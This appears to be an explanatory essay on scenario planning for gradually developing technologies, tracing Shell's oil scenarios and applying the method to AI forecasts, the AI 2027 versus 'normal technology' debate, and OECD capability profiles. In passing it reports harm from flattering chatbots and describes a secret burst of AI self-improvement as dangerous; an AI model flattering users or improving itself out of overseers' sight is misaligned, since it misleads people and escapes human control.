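# Scenario planning for technologies that may develop gradually: methods, intermediate stages and early signals

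## What scenario planning is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. An organisation writes several accounts of how the world around it might develop, then asks how its decisions would turn out in each. Military analysts in the United States and public planners in France developed early versions in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. Later users include state oil companies, the United Nations' AIDS programme and the parties to South Africa's transition from apartheid.

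Computing researchers took up scenario planning late. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. About two of these papers appeared each year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. Of the 59, 21 dealt mainly with artificial intelligence. AI is difficult to study with scenarios because it may change society through a long series of smaller advances, with no single moment of arrival. Solar power developed this way, and Shell's planners wrote about it from 1974 onwards, so it is a convenient example for explaining the basic terms.

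### Forecast, scenario, roadmap, plan

A forecast is a statement of how likely something is, or when it will happen, that people can later check. In January 1976 Shell's planners wrote that solar energy and other "exotics" would supply no more than one million barrels of oil equivalent a day before 1990. Jefferson (2022), who was Shell's chief economist at the time, quotes the line in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, drawing on the document and his memory of the work. The forecast gives a maximum quantity and a date, so anyone could check it against the energy statistics for 1990.

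A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. In 1992, Shell wrote two scenarios that ran to 2020. In New Frontiers, economies open up, energy demand grows quickly, and by 2020 solar panels and other renewable sources produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places. In Barricades, the world divides, poor people fall behind, and crises threaten the energy markets. A manager could ask whether a proposed refinery would be profitable in each scenario, which would be useful even if neither came true.

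A technology roadmap starts from a goal already chosen and sets out the technical steps towards it, usually with target dates. A roadmap for solar power might give targets for cell efficiency, price per watt and the cost of overnight storage in 2030 and 2035, along with the research each target needs. A plan commits particular people and money, as when an electricity company decides to buy a site this year, order panels next spring and close a coal unit two years later.

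Organisations often have distant goals but only short-term plans. In *Scenario building guidelines for sustainable innovation*, Haeberle, Parolin and Pigosso (2024) drew on the research literature and interviews at a manufacturer based in Denmark, and found that technology projects have short planning horizons, environmental targets sit far in the future, and no one connects the two.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

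How useful each of these documents is depends on what the planner does not know. Under risk, the planner can list the possible outcomes and estimate a probability for each, as in drilling for oil. Wack, who led much of Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, notes in *Scenarios* (1985) that the company's managers would stake $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what was in the ground. They could draw on geological theory, compare similar rock structures and spread the risk in familiar ways.

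Suppose, with invented figures, that a well costs $5 million and one well in five strikes oil worth $40 million. The average gain per well is 0.2 × 40 − 5 = $3 million. A company that drills one well has an 80% chance of losing its $5 million, but one that drills twenty unrelated wells has only about a 1% chance (0.8 to the twentieth power) of finding no oil.

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on the list of outcomes. The future price of oil was deeply uncertain in 1971, but Shell first treated it as a risk whose probabilities could be estimated. A company report that January described its method in its title as a "probabilistic approach". According to Jefferson, its writers apparently could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Jefferson, who had not yet joined Shell, recalls privately guessing $10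 to $12, which was in line with the rise that followed. Better arithmetic would not have corrected the report, because a calculation can only assign probabilities to outcomes that someone has listed.

*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of Shell's scenarios by two former employees, similarly objects that decision theory assumes all outcomes can be known. This is a little harsh, since a careful forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", though this gives a manager nothing specific to prepare for.

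Even when much about the future is uncertain, some consequences of events that have already happened can be predicted. Wack called these "predetermined elements". He gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that. Planners separate predetermined elements from critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose direction is unknown, and vary only the uncertainties between scenarios.

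### American and French beginnings

Herman Kahn, a physicist, worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s at RAND, an American think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so he had no record from which to estimate how one would go, and he wrote out hypothetical sequences of events. He became known to the public in 1960 through his book *On Thermonuclear War* (INFORMS, *Herman Kahn at RAND*). He then left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, which offered the technique to large companies. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) quotes Kahn and Wiener's 1967 definition of a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future".

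The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* advises starting from a reasonable version of the present and keeping people's behaviour believable. It also warns against staying with the most probable course, since history regularly produces events that observers would have dismissed beforehand.

The French philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger founded a school of thought called *la prospective* in the late 1950s. Its followers asked what future people should want and what present action would bring it nearer. Berger died in 1960, but the research centre continued, and by the mid-1960s its staff were applying the approach to education, the environment and regional planning. The approach suits a government with some power over the outcome better than a company that must adapt to other people's choices. Shell's planners knew both the American and French traditions. According to Wilkinson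 and Kupers, they avoided both the American habit of assigning probabilities and the French interest in what ought to happen, and required only that a scenario be plausible.

### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Shell turned to scenarios because its forecasting system covered only the next six years. Oil projects have long lead times (the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect), so managers soon judged six years too short. Longer-range studies suggested that oil would switch from a buyers' market to a sellers' market.

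Wack's team produced its first full set of scenarios in 1971. One continued existing trends, while the others explored much higher taxes by producer governments, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers found nothing in them to act on. The team then studied the oil-producing countries one by one. A government would keep raising output only if it had large reserves and a use for the money, and the planners concluded that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia could not usefully spend the income, and Indonesia had too little oil. The planners therefore expected producers to hold back supply out of national interest, even if they were not hostile to the West.

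The scenarios of September 1972 fell into two groups. The first group included a disruption in oil supply around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second showed managers what they would have to believe to expect continued expansion. One scenario in this group required three miracles at once: huge discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident, since no spare capacity would remain. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. The embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the disruption was expected.

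Sources disagree about how much Shell gained from its scenarios. Shell (2013) puts the benefit in the billions of dollars, from refineries and installations that the company sold or decided not to replace. The magazine strategy+business credits the scenarios with advance warning of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock and the 1986 collapse. Jefferson, who joined the team in January 1974, disagrees on several points. He notes that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. He argues that Wack and a senior colleague, Ted Newland, paid too little attention to the instability that led to the 1979 shock and prepared too late for the fall in prices that followed. He adds that the 1971 work encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, a costly stake that it gave up in 1981.

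In Jefferson's experience, the team influenced investment mainly by curbing unfounded optimism. That fits the company's own claim, which is about money it did not spend. But Wilkinson and Kupers, after interviewing almost every surviving veteran, had no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than its rivals, and they report that the scenario operation came close to closure at least three times. Andersson (2020) points out in *Ghost in a Shell* that a 1967 BP study also predicted that producers would restrict supply. Shell's scenarios seem to have prepared some managers for the shock, even though they were right only about its direction and not its date or size, but there is no way to compare how Shell would have done without them.

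Shell's scenarios also had a political use. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, worked from Wack's papers and British government records. Turnbull concludes that the scenarios did affect the company, which another historian had doubted, and that Shell used them to warn Edward Heath's government of a crisis and to discourage further nationalisation of oil. Andersson found that successive rounds of scenarios repeated the same contrast between a harmonious world of markets and a chaotic one under state control. Readers of any scenario set therefore have reason to ask which future its sponsor would prefer.

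### Three families of method

Scenario techniques have since multiplied, and Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) count more than two dozen in *The current state of scenario development*. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sort the field into three main schools in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*. Crawford describes the schools' guiding ideas as plausibility, probability and preference in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*.

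Intuitive logics is a workshop method in which a group discusses the forces shaping the future and writes stories it finds plausible. The usual version takes two critical uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combines them into a grid of four scenarios. Consultants know this version as the Shell method, although Wilkinson and Kupers say such grids were never central at Shell.

To make a probability-adjusted trend, analysts extend a measured trend into the future. They then adjust the projection for events that might change the trend, using estimates of how likely each event is and how large its effect would be.

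Formal combination of variables is characteristic of the later French school. Analysts list the possible values of each variable, work through the combinations and discard the inconsistent ones, as in morphological analysis.

### Why gradual change is awkward for the method

Many later scenarios, unlike Kahn's, do not describe a sequence of events. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2009), Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric redefined scenarios in the 1970s as alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Wilson's team, for instance, generated four versions of the American consumer market of 1980. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* likewise defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions, without mentioning a sequence.

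The omission matters little for a sudden shock such as an embargo, which affects a company within months. The company mostly needs to know how it would operate afterwards. But a technology that improves a little each year can remain short of its end state, the fully developed form described in a scenario, for decades, and companies have to make most of their decisions during that time.

Solar power illustrates the problem. In 1977 Shell's planners suggested that the cost of solar cells in 2000 might be only 10% of its 1985 level. A steady decline would take about 14% off the cost each year, leaving it at 46% of the 1985 level in 1990 and 22% in 1995. But the cost could also reach the same level by staying flat until 1995 and then falling 37% a year. A company deciding in 1990 whether to build a solar factory would want to know which path costs were following, and the figure for 2000 would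 not help. Shell's nuclear venture also ran into trouble in the intermediate years. It was easy to describe a world with far more nuclear power, but by June 1978 Jefferson's colleagues had concluded that lead times ruled out any significant advance in the next five years.

The search for contrast also leads planners to leave out middle courses. Wack's 1972 set included a scenario in which the world muddles through, but Wack dismissed it as "a totally artificial construct" that the team could not rationally justify. By the mid-1970s Shell commonly wrote three scenarios at a time, and managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 Shell usually wrote two, which removed that temptation but also left out any account of a middle course.

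Wilkinson and Kupers hold that the logic of a scenario's story matters more than what happens at its final date. In 1973, Wack's team at Shell wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the oil disruption by five years, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and by fifteen, roughly the time needed to pay it off. The planners used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Because these scenarios differ in timing but share an ending, they are more useful for planning for a gradual technology than the better-known pairs of contrasting scenarios.

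To plan for a technology that may develop gradually, the planner first defines the stages between the present and the end state, precisely enough that people can agree when each has arrived, and then estimates the pace from measured trends and expert judgement. The planner can then build scenarios that differ in speed, order and outcome, look for early signals of which one events are following, and revise the stages and dates as evidence comes in. Finally, the planner decides what to do, which includes settling in advance how much evidence is enough to act on.

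## The case for and against planning around intermediate stages

Planning for a gradual technology stage by stage takes more work than picturing its end state, and some people doubt it is worth doing. The dispute arises partly because "intermediate" can mean a stage in time, a level of capability, or a compromise between two camps.

An intermediate stage is a point in a technology's development between the present and the end state. Solar power was at such a stage in 1990, when panels worked but cost too much for most power stations.

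A level of capability describes what the technology can do, without specifying a date. An AI system that writes good software but cannot run a software company is at an intermediate level, and AI might stay at that level for a month or for fifty years.

A forecast chosen as a compromise between other people's estimates can shift even when nothing about AI has changed. If one group expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 and another expects it by 2070, the midpoint is 2050. If the second group changed its estimate to 2110, the midpoint would move to 2070.

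The world must pass through intermediate stages in time to get from the present to any end state. This does not mean that AI will pause at a middling level of capability, or that the truth lies halfway between two camps.

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) lists six scales on which people place AI: calendar date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. The same system can be near on one scale and far on another. For example, the US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, which date from the 1960s, through the 2050s, so an AI program installed in one today could still be running in thirty years with the same abilities.

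### Why plan for the stages

People have to make many decisions before a technology reaches its end state. Shell did with its refineries and reactors, and people now face similar choices about AI. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes one in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers. Someone who expects AI to replace all skilled work within a few years has a reason to make money quickly, while someone who expects it to amplify human work should spend those years building skills that complement it. A young researcher has to choose now, and Narayanan argues that a person who wrongly bets on replacement will have lost perhaps the best time in history to learn.

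Preparations for the end state may also need to be finished well before it arrives. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, defines its title phrase as AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. Systems far beyond human ability might come much later, but people will need safe ways to manage smarter-than-human AI as soon as it first appears. The essay also predicts that much of the important safety work will happen in this period, when researchers can practise on such systems and learn from serious but recoverable failures.

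Intermediate stages bring their own harms and benefits. In June 2025 three writers published a scenario in which AI reaches the level of a fairly clever person and stays there. They call this a "medium" future, one with large effects but no superintelligence. In their scenario, US unemployment passes 10% in January 2028 and reaches 25% by the end of 2029. Most people spend their free time on a network of AI-generated videos and companions. By 2035 medicine is advancing three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, and very few people have children. A government that prepared only for superintelligence, or only for its absence, would not be ready for these changes.

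Such effects are difficult to foresee. Narayanan and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Many people had instead predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, which had not happened.

Forecasters can check their predictions about intermediate stages within a few years. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, published the essay "What 2026 looks like". By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had judged its technical predictions remarkably accurate and its social predictions mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

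Readers can already check parts of the medium scenario as well. It projected that hiring for knowledge work would have fallen by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026, and that about 4% of people would still be clearly smarter than the best AI systems in spring 2027. In 2026 Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI was writing most code while the number of employed software engineers was still growing. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The scenario seems to have overestimated disruption to jobs and underestimated AI's intelligence, and both errors became apparent about nine years before its final date.

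### Baum's medium-term hypothesis

Baum hoped that attention to the medium term might also ease a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists want to concentrate on existing AI because its problems are definite and urgent. Futurists care most about AI with at least human-level intelligence because its consequences could be extreme. Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that some period in between is important by both groups' standards. The alternative is that the medium term is a "dead zone", too speculative for presentists and too insignificant for futurists.

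Baum counts AI as near-term if it exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term if it has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term if it falls in between. The hypothesis is more likely to hold if today's techniques, institutions and disputes last until someone builds human-level AI. Presentists would then recognise the issues, and futurists could use them to influence what comes later. A very long medium term would weaken the hypothesis, since presentists are unlikely to care about AI that is 500 years away.

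Baum tested the idea in four areas, using argument and historical examples. Governance institutions strongly supported it because they last so long. The permanent membership of the UN Security Council still reflects the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has operated since 1988. An AI body founded to address present problems might likewise survive until human-level AI arrives.

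The result was ambiguous for collective action, which here means cooperation between developers whose individual interests conflict with their common interest. Baum doubted that states would accept strong global regulation and noted that owners have trouble restricting access to software. Voluntary cooperation looked more promising but was too new to judge.

For corporate development, the answer depended on whether companies could profit in the short term from research towards human-level AI, which Baum left open. Military and national security agencies gave some support, since they plan over decades and had already studied both present and human-level AI, but Baum could not say whether they would have much part in building human-level AI.

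Baum did not survey either group, so this mixed result is about what they ought to care about, given their values. Events have since favoured the hypothesis on the corporate question. By 2026, companies that say they are racing towards self-improving AI were also selling coding agents built on their latest models, so the same products concerned both people worried about jobs today and people worried about superintelligence.

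### Objections to the middle

Murray objects that an intermediate scenario made by averaging two divergent ones may describe a world nobody expects. Suppose half of a group of economists think growth will stay at 2% a year, while the other half think AI will raise it to 15%. After ten years, the economy would be 1.2 times its present size in the slow world and 4 times in the fast one. At the average growth rate of 8.5%, it would be 2.3 times its present size. An electricity company that built for this outcome would have far too many power stations in the slow world and far too few in the fast one.

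An average can still summarise how uncertain a group is, but it makes a poor scenario because it doesn't describe the events that would produce growth of 8.5%. An economy that accelerated from 2% to 15% would pass through 8.5%, but it might stay near that rate for ten years or only a few months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about what causes such numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In the same month, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence.

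Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from invention to social effect into four steps. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. They expect the last step to take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. Learning to rearrange the factory around the assembly line and to change how workers were hired and trained took 40 years. If AI follows this course, faster progress in the laboratory will do little to speed up the slowest step.

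AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues in reply that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but a study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. In AI 2027, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, which can use each new model to help build the next.

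Narayanan and Kapoor think that both accounts are coherent, but that mixing them risks contradiction. For example, a forecaster might accept that AI will do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply, yet assume that people who lose one task will move to another, as they did with earlier technologies. But the AI would be better at the new task too, so predicting half as much unemployment as AI 2027's supporters do would not be a coherent middle view. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also suggest that their own view may already be the middle ground people are looking for.

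Others think AI cannot stay at an intermediate level for long. They expect either that progress will stop, because of a natural limit or a deliberate decision, or that AI will take over research and soon make present-day jobs, laws and politics irrelevant. The AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Its members agree that progress will be continuous, but they expect it to be steep, and compare it to the face of Mount Everest.

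An invented example shows why this matters to a planner. Suppose AI must pass through five levels to reach the end state, and the first lasts a year. If every level lasts a year, the process takes five years. If each lasts half as long as the one before, the process takes a little under two years, and the fifth level lasts about three weeks. A regulator that needs a year to bring in a rule could respond to most levels in the slower case. In the faster case, a rule begun at the start of the second level would take effect after the end state had arrived, so the regulator would have to prepare for all the later levels during the first.

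Events so far do not show whether an intermediate stage can last. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026), on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes machines that are already smarter than people, while most people live and work as before and productivity growth is good but not amazing. Such a stage is therefore possible, at least for a while. But the AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to start in a two-to-ten-year window that opens in 2027 at the earliest.

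### A test for intermediate positions

The objections rule out some intermediate positions but not others. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would hold progress at the proposed level, and for how long. A position is reasoned if its proponents can answer both questions. The figure of 8.5% growth fails this test because it comes only from arithmetic on other people's estimates. Wack's scenario of a world that muddles through also fails, since Wack could not justify it.

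*Intermediate Superintelligence* first explains why progress might be fast. Differences in skill multiply, so a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, needs four times as long to finish. But AI research also involves routine work and expensive training runs, and a cleverer researcher would still have to wait for the computers. The author cannot tell whether superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at this work, and expects the intermediate period to last "years (if not decades)". Other researchers can investigate these limits on speed, but the estimated duration is too vague to plan around.

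The medium scenario answers both questions more definitely. In it, raising AI much above the level of a clever person takes more computing power than anyone can supply, and this is still true in 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes such a low limit hard to believe, so a position can pass the test and still be wrong. Because the scenario named a barrier, though, readers could tell what evidence should change their minds.

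Narayanan and Kapoor pass the test with a different kind of barrier. They expect slow change in organisations to hold back the effects of AI for decades, however capable it becomes. Narayanan now says the framework applies unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improving AI. Even then, he expects limits outside the laboratory to remain, such as clinical trials that need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

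Because this barrier affects how AI is used, not what it can do, a planner can expect, without contradiction, very advanced AI in a society that has only begun to adapt to it, which was roughly the situation in 2026.

### Where the two camps agreed

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term, which events would soon settle, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised it with him. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

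The article lists eleven points on which its authors agree. The first two concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

The authors agree on six more points, mainly about policy. They think nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that current AI should not control critical systems. They want developers to be open about safety and accept audits, and governments to build up expertise. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

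The other three points are expectations about the coming years. One is that AI will be at least as important as the internet, which nobody can check soon. The table breaks the remaining two into separate claims. The benchmarks in the first row are standard tests of AI systems.

| Shared expectation | Where the camps differed | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | The AI 2027 authors saw some benchmarks as important evidence about automating AI research; Narayanan and Kapoor thought high scores said little about real jobs | Accuracy has risen sharply; the dates are still ahead |
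| At the end of 2029 AI might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | The AI 2027 authors expected a remedy within ten years, and plausibly within five; Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer | Reliability has improved slowly |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon | Undecided |
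| In early 2029 people will still do most jobs | None stated | Holding so far |
| In early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently | None stated | Overtaken in 2026 |

Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A company can use an agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, because the company can assign it only the tasks it does well. An agent with a 30% chance of failing at any task has the same accuracy but is much less useful.

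Some of the expectations are too cautious to score, because no outcome could prove them wrong. The authors wrote that AI outscoring experts was "possible", and that none of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight.

### The expectation that failed

The statement about new science was firmer, but advances in mathematics made it out of date within about a year. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the autumn AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid flow, and then proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both are among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, announced in 2000. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and has been validated in the proof-checking language Lean.

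A defender of the statement could reply, with some force, that mathematics is not an experimental science and that people still chose the problems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, likewise thinks that AI now has the intelligence to outperform the best people everywhere, and that the remaining obstacles are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation (Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*). In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

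But *Common Ground* did not limit its statement to experiments, and adding that limit afterwards would make the statement much easier to defend. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem. He criticises people who promise to reconsider their views after AI achieves some feat, then choose a new feat once it has. It is fair to conclude that the expectation failed for mathematics and remains open for sciences that depend on experiments.

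Other cautious observers were surprised too. In July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In October, Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggested that no one should expect a solution to the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and the proof came the next month. Tao has since said that mathematicians learned almost nothing from how the hypothesis was proved, so human understanding may now be growing more slowly than the list of solved problems.

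The mathematical results do little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis, that AI will spread slowly through society. They had written in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of that thesis. Their opponents also held the expectation that failed.

When opponents agree on a forecast, how much their agreement should raise confidence in it depends on whether they reached it separately. Suppose two forecasters each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. If they rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, which is no better than either forecaster alone.

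The two sides that wrote Common Ground were far from independent. They followed the same field, had debated each other several times, and rewrote the text until everyone was satisfied. Since April 2025, the AI 2027 team had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years, which brought them closer to the other side shortly before AI's advances in mathematics. Each side had its own reason to expect a fairly quiet period until 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow effects, and the AI 2027 team now placed the most dramatic changes in the 2030s. Probably neither side had much reason to question a sentence about scientific discovery.

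Agreement of this kind helps in choosing policies but not in finding out which camp is right. A government can require safety audits, which both camps support, without deciding who is right about 2035. But an event that both camps consider equally likely is not evidence for either. The authors promised to work on measures that would distinguish the two futures. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, have since begun testing AI on long, messy tasks, where high benchmark scores are least likely to indicate practical usefulness.

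## Defining the stages between the present and the end state

People could argue for years about whether an end state such as "AI that surpasses experts at nearly everything" had arrived, so planners need intermediate stages they can observe. They can look for these by working forwards from what the technology does today or backwards from what the end state would require. It helps to decide first whether a stage concerns what the technology can do, who uses it, or what it changes.

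### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three events that forecasters often confuse. A capability exists once a single AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use the capability in popular products or everyday work. Transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

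The distinction between capability, deployment and effects on jobs matters because the first two can arrive without the job losses that some people expect. By 2026, for example, AI was writing most new code, yet the number of software engineers was still growing.

According to Sarma and colleagues, computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most work, by 2030 may therefore agree with someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045.

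The gaps between these events vary widely. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months because people could use it over the internet without buying new machinery. Very capable AI might also help companies deploy it. A planner should therefore estimate each gap separately rather than copy the delay from electricity.

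Different decisions depend on different events. A security agency has to worry about an AI system that can help design a biological weapon even if only one company has it, while a ministry that retrains workers can wait for changes in the labour market. Some frameworks add an earlier stage based on inputs, such as the computing power a company uses to train a model. Officials may find computing power easier to check than a model's ability, but it is a crude measure, because the same amount can produce models of different ability and a developer can stay just below a threshold.

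Definitions can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, which they summarise as machines that outperform people at every task. The median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. After a year of unusually rapid progress, the date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, a shift about one-fifth the size of the gap between the two definitions.

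It is unclear how much of this gap is real. Sarma and colleagues first attribute it to the fact that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but later cite it as a framing effect, in which people answer differently when a question is worded differently. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, and 69 years would be a long time for employers to adopt them.

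The RAND report also describes high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet than beating everyone at everything. Anyone who cites a date from a survey should therefore include the exact question. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

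### Working forwards with a capability profile

A capability profile lists several abilities and gives a level for each. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has built one for AI with nine abilities and five levels. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote the scales. Level 1 covers problems that computing has already solved, such as finding information with Google Search. Level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. AI reaches a level only if it performs robustly and reliably at that level. Creativity and social interaction lack formal tests, so experts have to judge AI's level.

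Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, used these scales to write scenarios for the OECD. They started from ratings made in late 2024, when AI was at level 2 or 3 for every ability, and described four classes of scenario:

- In Progress Stalls, the scores in 2030 are about the same as in 2024.
- In Progress Slows, language reaches level 4 and most other abilities are at level 3.
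- In Progress Continues, six abilities reach level 4, while social interaction and the two abilities that involve robots and physical objects remain at level 3.
- In Progress Accelerates, AI matches people at everything except the two physical abilities, which reach level 4.

The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

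These four classes assume that the abilities keep advancing at roughly their current relative rates, so Hobbs and colleagues added variants in which some abilities move ahead or fall behind. "Simple Robots" is a version of Progress Slows in which robots do better than expected, so that language is at level 4 and the other abilities are at level 3. "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" are versions of Progress Continues.

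| Ability | Late 2024 | Forgetful AI, 2030 | Digital-Only AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in natural surroundings) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
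| Total | 22 | 30 | 30 |

Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI have the same average level, 3.3, so a single scale would put them at the same stage. But they would affect different people. Suppose a bookkeeping job needs level 4 in problem solving and memory, while a fruit-picking job needs level 4 in vision and level 3 in both physical abilities. Of these two jobs, Digital-Only AI could do only the bookkeeping and Forgetful AI only the fruit picking. A government that knew only the average would not know which workers to retrain.

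An average hides this because it lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which isn't possible in most jobs. Good eyesight, for example, doesn't help a bookkeeper who forgets last month's accounts. The levels are also ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, and even the totals have no exact meaning.

The same problem affects other single scores. Sarma and colleagues describe a scale on which 100% represents the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The scale's designers found critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory, which could keep a system out of many jobs however high its average rose. Reading GPT-5's score as a little over halfway to human ability can therefore mislead.

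A profile can still be too coarse. In late 2024, AI could search huge quantities of text but could hardly learn from experience, yet the OECD scales combine both abilities under "knowledge, learning and memory". Problem solving likewise covers both mathematics, where AI has since made rapid progress, and messier practical problems.

Ratings also go out of date. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time in 2030 are those that take a skilled person about four hours. The evaluator METR had already estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before Hobbs and colleagues published the scenario. Planners who use the profile should rate current systems again before deciding which stage comes next.

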